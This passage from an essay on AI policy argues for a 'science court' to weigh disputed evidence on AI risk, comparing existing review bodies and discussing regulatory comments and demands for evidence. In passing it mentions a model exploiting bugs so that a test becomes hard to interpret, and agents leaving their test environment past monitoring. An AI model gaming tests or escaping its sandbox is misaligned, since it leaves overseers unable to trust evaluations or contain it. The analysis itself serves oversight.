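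Protection from lawsuits would give a government agency little reason to take part in a hearing if it already had the outcome it wanted. A law could instead require officials who withdraw a model to defend their evidence before a panel by a fixed date.

### Findings before the model is out of date

Ball wrote in 2025 that companies already updated their models almost every week, and that an expensive ability became about ten times cheaper within a year. The aspartame board took eight months just to write its decision. If an AI court took that long, an attack that cost $100,000 to carry out with AI when the judges heard the evidence would, at Ball's rate, cost about $22,000 when they published their report.

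The organisers could save much of this time by agreeing on the rules, the referee and a list of possible judges before any dispute arose. Drexler's ranking would also help, because a hearing with a fixed end date would deal with the most important claims first.

The judges could also rule on whether a particular test reliably detects a dangerous ability, rather than on whether Fable 5 has that ability. Such a ruling would remain useful for later models. Testers could run the test on each new model in a few days, and the court would hold another hearing only if someone had evidence that the test no longer worked. That would happen eventually, because a model that exploits bugs can make a test hard to interpret, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

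Ball concludes more broadly from the pace of change that governments should regulate companies instead of individual models. Some claims about a company would also suit a science court, such as whether its monitoring catches agents that leave their test environment. The answer might hold for several models in a row if the company kept the same monitoring.

### What existing bodies do

The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, comes closest to a science court's final report. It summarises for governments the research on the risks of general-purpose AI, and it contains no policy recommendations. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI, so in Kantrowitz's scheme he would naturally be a case manager rather than a judge.

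The report can show where experts disagree without settling who is right. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues summarise its findings in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in *Science*. Some harms, such as scams and privacy violations, are already happening. There is only partial evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks, large effects on employment and loss of control, and experts make very different predictions about them.

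The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and write a yearly summary of the evidence. Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release by agreement with the developers. Small independent groups such as METR also test models, but Hadfield writes that they "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

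California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. Hadfield thinks this leaves companies assessing themselves. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its plan, but the company might do so and still be wrong about how dangerous its model was.

Hadfield prefers the Great American AI Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As she described it in June 2026, the government would license private verifiers to test the most powerful models, monitor their risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release. Hadfield helped to develop this scheme, so she is not neutral about its merits.

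| Body | Do both sides argue? | Cross-examination | Who judges the evidence | Published reasons | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No, but outside experts comment on drafts | No | The chair and the writers | Yes | None of its own |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | Its 40 members | Yes, in a yearly summary | None of its own |
| Government AI institutes | No | No | Their own staff | For some tests | For some models, by agreement |
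| METR's investigation at OpenAI | No, but OpenAI published its own account | No | The three investigators | Yes | Records, but not the main model |
| Verifiers under the federal bill | No | Only if the dispute reaches a court | Private verifiers with a licence | Reports to CAISI | Yes, for the most powerful models |
| Science court | Yes | Yes | Neutral scientists | Yes | Only if a law or the company allows it |

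The federal bill comes closest to the separation Kantrowitz wanted. CAISI would decide how much risk is acceptable, with advice from security agencies and outside experts, and the verifiers would measure whether a model exceeded it. But each verifier would both gather the evidence and judge it, and nobody would be assigned to find its mistakes until the attorney general went to court. The first neutral person to hear both sides would then be a judge with no scientific training. A science court could question the verifier and the developer before the case reached the judge, and its report would give the judge a better basis for a decision.

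None of the existing bodies gives an opponent the right to ask questions. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues organised a debate on extinction between two opposing groups, but it had no judges and concerned a forecast that no one could check.

### What American regulators receive now

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 substantial comments that American agencies received on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against a sample they had marked by hand.

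Companies cited fewer sources in these comments than most other groups did, although other researchers had warned that well-funded participants can gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment and slightly fewer than that for a civil society comment. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies, which mostly cited websites.

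Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. The numbers are suggestive, but citations aren't necessarily good evidence. A long list of articles may be a biased selection, and a company that describes its own tests may tell an agency more than a university that cites twenty papers. More worryingly, companies may have useful test results and leave them out. An agency that has only the comments can't detect this, whether it reads them or counts their citations.

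Much of the research was also very new. About 42 per cent of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review when the commenter cited them. This share did not differ reliably between companies and universities. The field moves so fast that an agency would miss a lot if it ignored preprints, but if it uses them, its staff have to work out for themselves which ones are sound.

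Many commenters also cited their own work. In this part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters produced 55 per cent of the self-citations. They included universities and civil society groups as well as companies, so an official cannot guard against one-sided evidence only by discounting industry submissions.

Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any of this changed a regulator's mind. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Comments also do little to make opponents answer each other. A company can send an agency 30 pages without responding to any criticism in a university's comment, much as the signers of the 1975 letters on nuclear power failed to address each other's arguments.

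### Is asking for evidence a way to delay?

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject it because there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of a threat to human existence may arrive too late to be useful. But they argue that governments have to choose which dangers to spend money on, and that nobody expects them to prepare for an alien invasion, for example.

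Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from getting the evidence. Companies disclose what suits them, and researchers study what is easy to measure. A technology can also look safe until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The whole shuttle fleet had made 24 safe flights by then, but even that was weak reassurance. If each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe flights would still happen about 8 per cent of the time.

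They also argue that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled passages and ask readers to guess who wrote them. The passages come from 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the letter to Newsom. They sound alike, but this shows only that honest and dishonest people can ask for evidence in the same words. Tobacco companies were casting doubt on studies of people who had already fallen ill. Nobody has yet observed the kind of AI catastrophe that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, so its opponents were not denying evidence of the same sort.

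Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because registering models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess risks would produce evidence.

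The two camps are closer than their dispute suggests. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in *Science* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. Anyone who sincerely wants more evidence about AI should find it hard to oppose rules that make companies disclose it, unless the cost is disproportionate. Officials could use support for such rules as a rough test of whether a call for evidence is an attempt to delay.

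The two kinds of rule are not always clearly separate. SB 1047 would have imposed process rules, requiring developers to write safety plans and hire auditors, but it would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A legislature that wanted only the evidence could have required the plans and audits without restricting releases.

A science court could become another excuse for waiting, especially if officials put off the process rules until it had reported. Those rules would have to come first, because the court would depend on them for much of its evidence. The judges would also have to avoid making proof the condition for action, which they could do by publishing a probability instead. Casper and colleagues quote S.J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped the company deny the dangers of smoking before he turned against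 it. He called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".
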